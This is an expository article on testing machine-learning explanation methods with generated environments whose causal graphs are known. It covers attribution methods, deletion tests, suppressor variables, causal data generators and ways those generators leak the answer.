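# Generated environments with known causal graphs as tests of explanation methods

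## Why explanation methods need tests with a known answer

In machine learning, an explanation method is a procedure for finding what made a trained model produce a particular output, such as certain pixels, table columns, words, or parts of the model itself. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade or so, and people apply them to models in medicine, finance and law, partly to catch errors and biases. The methods themselves are harder to check, because nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary trained model. Experimenters can get around this by choosing a system of causes and effects, writing a program that generates data from it, training a model on those data, and comparing each method's explanation with the one that the chosen system implies.

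Suppose a network labels a photograph correctly, and two methods highlight different parts of it as the reason. We can't tell which method is right by looking at the photograph or by reading the network's millions of weights. Such conflicts are common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six popular methods to several models, including a standard image classifier. They ranked the pixels by importance under integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two methods that use the network's derivatives. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.001, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide patches of the picture and measure the change in output, had a correlation of 0.90 over patches. This agreement is not evidence that LIME and KernelSHAP are correct, because both fit a linear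 model to the outputs for partly hidden pictures and could share a mistake.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had encountered disagreements between explanations. In a separate online study, 14 participants said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

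### Kinds of explanation

Most tests are of *feature attribution* methods, which score each input feature by its contribution to the output. When the features are pixels, the scores form an image called a *saliency map*.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. It misleads where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so the feature looks almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoids this by taking a reference input, the baseline $x'$, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

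$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, this recovers the full 0.993. SmoothGrad keeps the plain gradient but averages it over noisy copies of the input.

LIME perturbs the input many times, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. Features are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's score is its average effect on the output when it is added. KernelSHAP estimates this average from a sample. Until a feature is added, it must hold some other value, which the user has to choose.

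A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a bank's model rejecting a loan application, where the explanation might be that a higher salary would have reversed the decision. A *concept effect* measures how much a property people have a name for, such as the politeness of a letter, affects the output. Accounts of *internal components* attribute the output to parts of the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a small test of one such account on a language model, using 100 pairs of texts that differ by a known edit. SHAP scores identified the affected internal features fairly well when the edit inserted something, at 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the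 figure was 0.52 when the edit removed something.

Some disagreements between attribution methods are harmless. Sarpong and Commey take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for their own comparisons, so a test has to specify the comparison before it can define which features are important.

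Mathematical axioms alone cannot establish that an explanation is correct. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that it is hard to tell whether an attribution reflects a quirk of the data, the network or the method. They therefore proposed axioms, such as that a feature must score zero if the model's function does not depend on it. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but not as a definition of correctness. They argue that the inventors of many methods never stated what problem the method solves. For example, they point out that the original LIME paper does not define which features LIME should highlight, so its output can be judged only against the algorithm itself.

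### Causal graphs and generated data

The vocabulary for stating a known answer comes from the study of causation. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use an example with three variables: a person's education or motivation ($L$), whether the person enrols in a job-training programme ($A$), and whether the person later has a job ($Y$). A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another says that changing the first can change the second. Here the arrows run from $L$ to $A$, from $L$ to $Y$ and from $A$ to $Y$. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable, with a random noise term $\varepsilon$ for whatever the model leaves out:

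$$L = f_L(\varepsilon_L), \qquad A = f_A(L, \varepsilon_A), \qquad Y = f_Y(L, A, \varepsilon_Y).$$

The equations contain more information than the graph. The graph shows that training may affect employment, but not whether it raises or lowers employment, or by how much.

An *intervention* sets a variable directly, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, the flame no longer depends on the gas knob or the igniter, but how the meat cooks still depends on the flame. In the training example, an intervention on $A$ replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other two equations unchanged, as if an official assigned people to the programme regardless of their motivation.

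Motivation is a *confounder* here, a common cause of enrolment and employment that can create a misleading association between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme has no effect and half the population is motivated. 80% of motivated people enrol and 70% find work, while 20% of the others enrol and 30% find work. Then 62% of those who enrolled have jobs, against 38% of those who did not, a gap of 24 percentage points. An intervention that enrolled everyone would lead to the same 50% employment as one that enrolled nobody. A model given only enrolment data would still predict employment better by using it, so a cause of the model's output need not be a cause of the outcome.

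*Procedural generation* means using a program to create many task instances from parameters and random seeds, instead of designing each by hand. Game designers and AI researchers have long made levels and training environments this way (*DiscoGen*, 2026). In *GTAGym* (2026), a set of video-game tasks for AI agents, a template fixes the scene, the available objects and the evaluator. The program then draws the remaining settings within the user's bounds, for example a driving route of 200 to 500 metres with two to five turns. For the job-training example, a program would draw the three noise terms from a seed, solve the equations in order and write out one person's record. It could also rerun the same seed with enrolment set by hand to show what would have happened to that same person, which no real dataset allows. Procedural generation without a known causal graph still produces varied tasks,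 but it provides no known answer for scoring explanations.

### The usual substitutes for a known answer

The easiest check is whether an explanation looks sensible to people who know the subject. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a radiologist would likely trust a cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on tissue the radiologist also considers cancerous. A catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses *plausibility* for agreement with human judgement and *fidelity* for agreement with a rationale that the data-generating process uniquely defines. The two differ when a model has learned something people did not expect. It may have found a valid reason that the annotators missed, or it may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the cause the designer intended. An explanation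 that accurately describes a shortcut will look wrong to people who expect the intended cause. In the online study by Krishna and colleagues, one participant looking at a model of reoffending risk remarked that an explanation gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the data were biased, that explanation would be the more useful one even though it looked odd.

The *pointing game* tests whether a saliency method highlights what people expect. Somebody draws a box around the labelled object in each picture, and the method scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box. Variants measure how much the highlighted region overlaps the object. The test remains in use, and *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) extends it from image classifiers to models that match pictures with text. To show how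 the test can fail, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that detects baseball bats. The network may have learned to look for a hitter and a glove and ignore the bat. A correct map would then highlight the hitter and the glove and score a miss, while a map that highlighted the bat would score a hit but misdescribe the network. The score conflates the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. High test accuracy does not separate them, because a shortcut can produce high accuracy too. This matters because finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons for drawing saliency maps.

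*Deletion* tests don't rely on human expectations. The experimenter overwrites pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the model's output for the class as it falls. A smaller area under this curve means a better result for the explanation method. *Insertion* tests do the reverse, restoring pixels to an empty image. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes both tests as established and widely adopted.

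It is difficult to choose what to overwrite the pixels with. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods under deletion depended heavily on the filler. They also proved that the choice of filler determines which methods score best even in a linear model, where the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the output, so methods that rank features by that product, such as integrated gradients, score best. Adding uniform noise to the feature instead shifts the output by $w_i$ times the noise. The size of the shift then depends on the feature's weight but not its value, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best.

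A half-erased photograph is also unlike the images the network was trained on, so if the output drops, the cause may be the lost information or just the strangeness of the picture. Picard and colleagues found that, among the existing fillers they tried, those that removed information well also tended to make the pictures less like the training images.

Sarpong and Commey describe one attempted fix, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in which the experimenter masks the top-scoring features throughout the dataset, trains a fresh model, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from random masking. Retraining addresses the problem of unfamiliar images, but every measurement requires a full training run, and the result concerns the new model rather than the original. The new model may have learned to use whatever features were left. A faster check replaces the model's weights with random values.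 A saliency map that barely changes cannot have been describing the model, and at least one well-known method, guided backpropagation, fails in this way. Passing is weak evidence, since a map can depend on the weights and still point to the wrong features. Sarpong and Commey also cite work in which the method ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

### The four parts of a generated test

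A test with a known answer needs a generator, a reference explanation, a model known to use the intended causes, and a scoring rule. SMERF, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, is small enough to illustrate all four.

The generator draws white objects at random positions on a black image of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, giving twelve possible combinations. In one version of the task, the label is 1 when both boxes are present and 0 otherwise. The causal graph for this version has an arrow from each box to the label and none from the letter.

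The reference explanation follows from that rule. When both boxes are present, a saliency map should cover them and avoid the letter. When one or both are missing, the reference has no highlighted region. This choice is debatable, because a missing box determined the label.

Comparing an explanation with the known rule is useful only if the model has learned that rule. According to DFKI, evaluations of this type generally assume that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons. Kim and colleagues checked this by testing their trained network on unseen pictures from each of the twelve combinations, where it was almost perfectly accurate. A network that relied on the letter would have failed on some of them, since every letter occurs with both labels. They could also generate pictures that differed in a single object to confirm which objects affected the prediction.

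They scored each map by dividing the area shared by the highlighted and reference regions by the total area the two regions cover. They counted a map as correct if it scored above 0.5, a threshold they call lenient for pictures this simple.

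## How a task is generated from a chosen causal graph

Kim and colleagues wrote the rule behind their box pictures by hand. More general generators start from a causal graph that the experimenter specifies or a program samples at random. The generator then gives each variable an equation, computes the values, turns them into an input for the model, and stores the ground truth for scoring.

For example, an invented room might contain a key, a lever, a lamp and a door. The key is present half the time and, independently, the lever is up half the time. The door opens only if the key is present and the lever is up. The lamp matches the lever 90% of the time (lit when the lever is up, dark when it is down) and has no effect on anything. A model takes the states of the key, lever and lamp as input and has to predict whether the door is open.

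### From the graph to a finished task

The graph must be a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Otherwise the program could not compute every cause before its effects. The variables $K$, $L$, $C$ and $D$ stand for the key, lever, lamp and door. Arrows run from $K$ to $D$, from $L$ to $D$ and from $L$ to $C$, and no arrow leaves $C$.

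*CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) draws a random graph by arranging the variables in a line and picking each variable's causes from those before it. No loop can form, because every arrow points forward. The user sets the graph's density. Ten variables allow 45 forward arrows, so a user who wants about 20 includes each with probability 20/45, or about 0.44. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method that ends by shuffling the variables. Without the shuffle, the order of the columns in a table would reveal the causal order.

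Each variable then needs an equation and a noise term. In the room, let every noise term $U$ be a random number between 0 and 1, and write 1 for present, up, lit or open and 0 for the opposite. The equations are

$$K=\mathbf{1}\{U_K<0.5\},\qquad L=\mathbf{1}\{U_L<0.5\},$$

$$C=\begin{cases}L & \text{if } U_C<0.9\\ 1-L & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad D=K\times L,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. CausalProfiler handles yes/no and categorical variables in much the same way. It divides the range of the noise into regions, and each region has its own table from causes to effect. The lamp has two regions, one that copies the lever and one that reverses it. The door has only one, so its causes settle its value completely. For numerical variables the usual equation is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, and CausalProfiler also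 offers small neural networks with random weights.

The program now draws the noise from a random seed and solves the equations, computing each cause before its effects. Suppose it draws $U_K = 0.31$, $U_L = 0.12$ and $U_C = 0.95$. The key is present and the lever is up, so the door opens. The lamp stays dark because this draw falls in the 10% of cases where it fails.

Rendering turns these values into input for a model. The same room could become a table row (1, 1, 0), a picture, a few sentences that a language model writes from the values, or a place that an agent can walk around in. The renderer usually adds details that don't affect the answer, such as the position of the key or the colour of the walls. It has to leave out the state of the door, because the model must predict it.

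For each room, the generator should store the seed, the noise, the four values and each object's position in the picture or text. It should also store the graph and the equations for the whole task. Panayiotou and colleagues use the term "causal dataset" for the combination of a causal question, its correct answer, the data, the graph, and the assumptions that hold, such as the absence of hidden common causes.

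Whether the picture shows the lever is also a setting. If it doesn't, the lamp becomes the best available evidence about the lever, and a good model will use it. In this situation CausalProfiler outputs a graph of only the visible variables, with a double-headed arrow between the lamp and the door marking their hidden common cause.

Finally, the experimenter needs two kinds of intervention. An *intervention on the world* sets a variable in the underlying state and regenerates everything downstream. In the room above, setting the lever to down with the same noise shuts the door. It also lights the lamp, because the lamp is still in its unreliable 10%. An *intervention on the input* changes only what the model receives, for example by painting a lowered lever over the raised one while leaving the rest of the picture and the stored state alone. The picture would then show a lowered lever and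 a dark lamp, although lowering the lever in the world would have lit the lamp.

As in the job-training example, the program can replay a single case with one variable changed, because it has stored that case's noise. With real data, an analyst would first have to infer the noise from what happened.

### Association and effect in the room

The lamp predicts whether the door is open but doesn't affect it. Among rooms with a lit lamp, the lever is up in 90% and the key is present in half, so the door is open in $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ of them. Among rooms with a dark lamp, the lever is up in 10%, so the door is open in $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The lamp's association with the door is the difference, $0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40$.

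The average causal effect compares interventions instead. Using $do(C=1)$ for "set the lamp to lit by hand", it is

$$E[D \mid do(C=1)] - E[D \mid do(C=0)].$$

Switching the lamp on or off by hand leaves the key and the lever as they were, so the door is open in a quarter of rooms either way, and the lamp's effect is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. Putting the key in place opens the door whenever the lever is up, which is half the time, and removing the key keeps it shut, so the key's average effect is 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for the lever.

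| Variable | Door open when it is 1 | Door open when it is 0 | Association | Door open after setting it to 1 | Door open after setting it to 0 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key ($K$) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lever ($L$) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Lamp ($C$) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

These numbers depend on the settings as well as on the graph. If the lever were up in only 10% of rooms, the key's average effect would fall to 0.1, although the door would still work the same way.

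The lamp's reliability controls how good a shortcut it is. If the lamp matches the lever with probability $p$, its association with the door is $0.5(2p - 1)$. At $p = 0.5$ the lamp carries no information. At $p = 1$ it always agrees with the lever, and no amount of watching could tell the two apart. At 0.9, a model that uses the key and the lamp and ignores the lever is still 95% accurate, because it errs only when the key is present and the lamp is wrong. (Always predicting a shut door would be 75% accurate.)

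### Generators built for causal learning

The five generators below are much larger than this one. They were designed to test whether an algorithm or agent can learn about causes, or transfer what it has learned to a new task, rather than to test explanations. An experimenter can still use them because they give access to the true causal structure, but has to add the rest of the explanation test.

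*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a "chemistry" environment that resembles the room. Objects of different shapes sit on a five-by-five grid, which the program draws as an image of 50 by 50 pixels. The variables are the objects' colours. An agent acts by changing an object's colour, which cuts the object off from its causes. A table gives the probabilities that objects downstream then change colour. The user can supply the graph or have the program generate one, and can set the number of objects, the number of colours and the amount of randomness. Reproducing the room in this environment would take four shapes and two colours.

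The shape of the graph affects how hard the task is. Ke and colleagues trained models to predict the results of actions and then used them to reach a goal. With five objects and five colours, the models did best on graphs where changing one object affects at most one other. Chains were much harder, since changing one object can affect every later one. Effects in this environment follow their causes immediately, so it can't test whether a method for explaining agents would find a cause many steps in the past.

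Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed Alchemy, a 3D video game from DeepMind, to test whether agents get better at learning new tasks of a familiar kind. The player dips stones into potions, which can change a stone's size, colour or shape, and so change its value, which ranges from −3 to +15 points. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does. It stays the same for an episode of ten one-minute trials, after which the program draws another from 167,424 possibilities. Some regularities hold in every episode. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects.

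Wang and colleagues describe the chemistry as a causal graph, but of a different kind from the room's. Its nodes are the eight possible appearances of a stone, which form the corners of a cube, and an edge means that some potion turns one appearance into another. The opposite potion reverses the change, so the graph contains loops. To use Alchemy in explanation tests, an experimenter would have to rewrite this as a graph of variables, with arrows to the stone's next appearance from its current appearance, the potion's colour and the chemistry.

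The results also show that knowing the world's causal structure is not enough to explain an agent's choices. An ideal player that reasons correctly about every possible chemistry scored 284 points per episode. The better of two trained agents scored 156, barely above the 146 of a strategy that applies potions at random until a stone reaches its maximum value. The agent was apparently making little use of the chemistry, so an explanation of its choices that relied on the chemistry would probably be wrong. The same type of agent scored 155 in a symbolic version without graphics, so poor vision was not the reason. With both versions, an experimenter could also check whether an explanation method fails only when the input consists of pixels.

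*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a robot with three fingers that builds shapes out of blocks. The user can set gravity, friction, colours, and the size and mass of the blocks, at the start of an episode or during it. Eight task generators produce goals that range from pushing one block to building irregular structures. The agent receives either a list of measurements or six camera images, three of the current scene and three of the goal. Most settings have two separate ranges, so an experimenter can train on one and test on the other. Block mass, for instance, runs from 0.015 to 0.045 in one range and from 0.045 to 0.1 in the other.

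Users can change the values in CausalWorld but not the laws of physics that connect them. Ke and colleagues criticise this restriction, but it matters less for explanation tests. An experimenter could match block colour to block mass during training, making colour a cue much like the lamp, then break the link and see whether the agent behaves differently. Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games, offers similar control over a game's state. A bigger obstacle is that the agent has to be competent before there is much to explain. None of the three learning algorithms that Ahmed and colleagues tried in 2020 learned to stack two blocks.

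CausalProfiler and CausalArena generate tables of data instead of worlds. CausalProfiler is for evaluating methods that estimate causal effects. Its users define a class of causal graphs, equations and questions, and the program samples from it. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fixed but growing collection of 1,200 structural causal models for evaluating *causal discovery*, the task of recovering a graph from a table of data. Of these models, 1,000 are synthetic, and their variables have no names or meanings.

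| Setting | CausalProfiler | CausalArena, synthetic part |
|---|---|---|
| Number of variables | 5 to 15 unless the user changes it | 10, 20, 30, 50 or 100 |
| Graphs | Random with a chosen density, or supplied by the user | Ten families, including chains, trees, layers and graphs with hubs |
| Equations | Linear by default; also neural networks and tables | 16 families, including linear, polynomial, periodic and threshold equations |
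| Noise | Uniform between −1 and 1 by default | 15 families |
| Rows per table | 1,000 by default | 1,000 in the main comparison |
| Interventions in the data | None; the program uses them only to compute correct answers | None, or 200 of the 1,000 rows |

The other 200 models in CausalArena have variables with meanings. Half describe processes in areas such as healthcare and transport, and half use scientific formulas. One describes a day of wildfire smoke with 20 variables and 26 arrows. Outdoor smoke, leaks in the house and air filters determine the true level of indoor pollution, which affects the dose a person inhales and their symptoms. A cheap household sensor gives a noisy reading of the indoor level. Like the lamp, this reading tracks a cause without being that cause, so a model that predicts symptoms could easily rely on it.

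To turn such a table into an explanation test, an experimenter would choose one column as the target and train a model to predict it from the others. Some of those columns may be effects of the target. For example, if the target were the true indoor pollution, a good model should use the sensor reading because it is excellent evidence of the pollution, even though the reading causes nothing. The experimenter therefore has to remove such columns or decide beforehand how to score an explanation that highlights them.

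The choice of equations can also change which method looks best. Panayiotou and colleagues compared four methods for estimating causal effects on graphs of 15 to 20 variables. A method based on diffusion models had the lowest average error when the equations were linear and the highest when they were small neural networks. Sampling equations from a wider range only partly solves this problem. Panayiotou and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of discrete models, their program can produce every dataset in the class, but some remain very unlikely. It will rarely produce linear relationships unless the user asks for them. Explanation methods may be just as sensitive to these choices, so their ranking on one kind of equation is weak evidence of how they would rank on others.

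### How generators leak the answer

A generator can also give away the answer through a pattern that its designer never intended. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found such a pattern in the simulated data that researchers commonly used to compare causal discovery methods. It shows up in a chain of three variables, where each is the previous one plus fresh noise:

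$$X_1 = N_1,\qquad X_2 = X_1 + N_2,\qquad X_3 = X_2 + N_3.$$

If the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1, the variances add up along the chain, so $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has 2 and $X_3$ has 3. Anyone can then recover the causal order by sorting the columns by variance, without any causal reasoning.

The same pattern appears in other graphs. If an arrow has weight $w$ and the cause and the noise are independent, the effect's variance is the noise variance plus $w^2$ times the cause's variance. The effect therefore varies more than its cause whenever $w$ has an absolute value of at least 1, and often when it is smaller. Reisach and colleagues measured the pattern with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths on which the last variable has a higher variance than the first. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is chance level.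 The average was above 0.94 in their simulated linear graphs and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two much more sophisticated methods, on the usual simulated data. When they rescaled every column to the same variance, NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise did far worse. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57. Real variances also depend on the choice of units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 without changing its causes.

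Rescaling doesn't remove every trace of the causal order. In the three-variable chain, the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.71 and the correlation between $X_2$ and $X_3$ is 0.82, because fresh noise makes up a smaller share of the variance further down the chain. Rescaling leaves these correlations unchanged, so guessing that the causal order follows rising correlations will beat chance. In their 2023 paper, Reisach and colleagues found that $R^2$, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can explain, also tends to rise along the causal order. In the chain it is 0.50 for $X_1$, 0.75 for $X_2$ and 0.67 for $X_3$, so sorting by $R^2$ puts two of the three pairs in the right order. On common simulated data, an algorithm that sorts by $R^2$ could match or beat established methods. Nobody knows how common this $R^2$ pattern is in real data.

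Algorithms that learn from generated examples can absorb such patterns during training. *TabCausal* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a narrow generator can teach a causal discovery model shortcuts that work only for that generator's kinds of graph, equation and noise. Publishing a generator adds to the problem because its tasks may end up in the training data of later models, so CausalArena has released only half of its collection so far. When methods had only observational data, a pretrained model called FoundCause led on all three parts of CausalArena, but its F1 score was 0.62 on the synthetic part and 0.21 on 13 real tables. F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. Experts drew up the graphs for the real tables, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those graphs.

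Explanation tests can leak in similar ways. If the program always draws the key and the lever larger than the lamp, a method that highlights large objects will score well without examining the model. If the causes of the target in a table happen to have the highest variances, ranking the columns by variance will look like a good explanation. Reisach and colleagues recommend including their sorting algorithm in every comparison of causal discovery methods, to show how much of a score the leak could account for. An experimenter can do the same for explanation tests by scoring a few trivial methods that never consult the model. If these do well, the experimenter should fix the generator before comparing anything else.

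## What the correct explanation is and how a method is scored against it

A trained model can depend on different features from the causes in the causal graph, so the graph alone does not determine which features an explanation should highlight. In the room, the key, the lever and the lamp are all associated with the door, but only the key and the lever affect it. One model might compute "key present and lever up", while a slightly less accurate one computes "key present and lamp lit". An explanation of the second model that highlights the lever is wrong about the model, even though the lever does affect the door.

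A generated task has at least three possible reference explanations: the features associated with the target, the causes of the target, and the features that the model's function depends on. The experimenter has to choose one before scoring an explanation, because the same explanation can score perfectly against one reference and very badly against another.

### One explanation, three verdicts

Haufe and colleagues show how far the references can diverge with a tiny task they call Example B. Let the target $Y$ be either −1 or 1, and let $X_2$ be a number that has nothing to do with $Y$. The other feature is

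$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

A model that sees $X_1$ and $X_2$ can predict $Y$ perfectly by adding them, so the best model is $f = X_1 + X_2$.

Suppose $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, which makes $X_1 = -2$. A common way to explain a linear model is to multiply each input by its weight. Both weights are 1, so $X_1$ gets a score of −2 and $X_2$ gets 3. The scores add up to the prediction, as they should, but $X_2$ gets the larger score even though it is unrelated to $Y$.

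| Reference explanation | Features in it | Does $X_2$ deserve a score? |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with $Y$ | $X_1$ | No |
| Causes of $Y$ | None | No |
| The function depends on them | $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Yes |

No feature causes $Y$, because the arrows run from $Y$ and $X_2$ into $X_1$.

The two kinds of intervention also give different results here. Raising $X_2$ from 3 to 5 in the world lowers $X_1$ to −4 and leaves the output at 1. Overwriting the 3 with a 5 only in the input, with $X_1$ left at −2, raises the output to 3. The function depends on $X_2$, but its output is statistically independent of $X_2$ over all the cases the world can produce. Haufe and colleagues conclude that it is unclear what people mean when they say a model "uses" a feature.

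For its causal reference, *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) rescales each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It defines the feature's effect as the average value of $Y$ after someone sets the feature to 1, minus the average after someone sets it to −1. This is the average causal effect from the room with different end points. The paper compares this effect with SHAP scores on five small graphs. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$, changing $X_1$ would change $Y$, but SHAP gives $X_1$ little importance because the predictor can read $X_2$ directly. In another graph, the feature is an effect of $Y$. SHAP scores it highly because it predicts $Y$ well, although changing it would not change $Y$. An explanation that describes its model accurately can therefore miss causes and include features that aren't causes.

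### Suppressor variables and the statistical association property

In Example B, $X_2$ is a *suppressor variable*, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to judge how unusual a patient's blood pressure is. A doctor who saw a high score for age might wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

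Example A is a noisier version. The target $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, $X_1$ equals $Y$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is pure noise. The two noise terms are normally distributed with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the weights of the best classifier, scaled so that their squares add up to 1:

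$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and $c = 0.8$, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the only informative feature. The suppressor belongs in the model because it raises accuracy from about 87% with $X_1$ alone to about 97% with both features.

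The imbalance can be larger. In one example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, the best classifier gives a channel with no class information twice the weight of the channel that has it. The paper warns that a surgeon who relied on such weights to locate a brain function could cut the wrong tissue.

To rule out such misreadings, Haufe and colleagues propose the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if a feature gets a nonzero score only when it is statistically associated with the target:

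$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y,$$

where $e_j$ is the score of feature $j$ (beyond what chance would produce) and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The arrow goes one way, so a method may ignore an associated feature that the model doesn't need.

Most popular methods lack the property. Haufe and colleagues list these:

- plain gradients and integrated gradients
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass the output back through a network layer by layer
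- LIME
- Shapley values and both common forms of SHAP
- counterfactual explanations
- permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the loss of accuracy
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies
- pixel flipping, a deletion test

Deleting the suppressor $X_2$ makes the model worse in both examples, so a deletion test gives a method a higher score for highlighting $X_2$.

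Some methods do give the suppressor zero in Example A. Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In Example B, if both values of $Y$ are equally common, it gives 1 to $X_1$ and 0 to $X_2$. Wilming and colleagues identify other such methods, including FIRM and M-plots, which compare the model's average output between cases with different values of the feature. All of these methods rely on how the features vary together in the data, whereas a gradient comes from the model alone.

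The statistical association property also has a weakness, which Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* with a product of two variables. For example, a hallway light might have two switches, each equally likely to be at −1 or 1, with the light given by $Y = X_1 X_2$. Knowing one switch's position doesn't help predict the light, but knowing both determines it. Both switches cause the light and any accurate model must use both, yet under the property neither may receive a score. The property is therefore too strict as a general requirement. It works for tasks like Examples A and B, and a designer who knows the equations can check for features that matter only in combination.

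Martin and Haufe want to keep such combinations without crediting suppressors. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Measured glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes. The reason is that once the glucose reading is known, a large breakfast offers another explanation for a high value. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population and become associated only after one conditions on their common effect, a distortion known as *collider bias*.

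They propose measuring each feature's association with the target while setting the other features by intervention instead of observing them. Breakfast then scores zero, but glucose keeps its score even though it is an effect of diabetes, so a feature with a nonzero score is not necessarily a cause. The calculation also requires the causal graph, which an experimenter has in a generated task but a hospital usually does not.

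### Should an explanation describe the model or the world?

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), by contrast, separate the true features of an object from the numbers that someone enters into the algorithm. Whatever causes what in the world, the entered numbers cause the output, and in their view an attribution should describe that relation. On this account, the score of 3 for $X_2$ is correct, and it is a mistake to read it as a statement about $Y$.

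This position has a practical advantage because anyone who can run the model can change an input and observe the output, even without knowing the causal graph. But some of the altered inputs could never occur. In Example B, the input $(-2, 5)$ produced an output of 3, although $Y$ can only be −1 or 1. Such inputs are harmless in a linear model, but with a neural network they raise the same problem as the unfamiliar inputs in a deletion test.

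Haufe and colleagues reply that people want explanations for purposes such as scientific discovery or choosing a treatment, which a description of the function can't serve. The table below lists what several users would want to know about Example B.

| Question | What answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs can a developer remove without changing the predictions? | The function | Neither |
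| Could a faulty sensor for $X_2$ change the output? | The function | Yes |
| Which feature, taken alone, carries information about $Y$? | Association with the target | $X_1$ |
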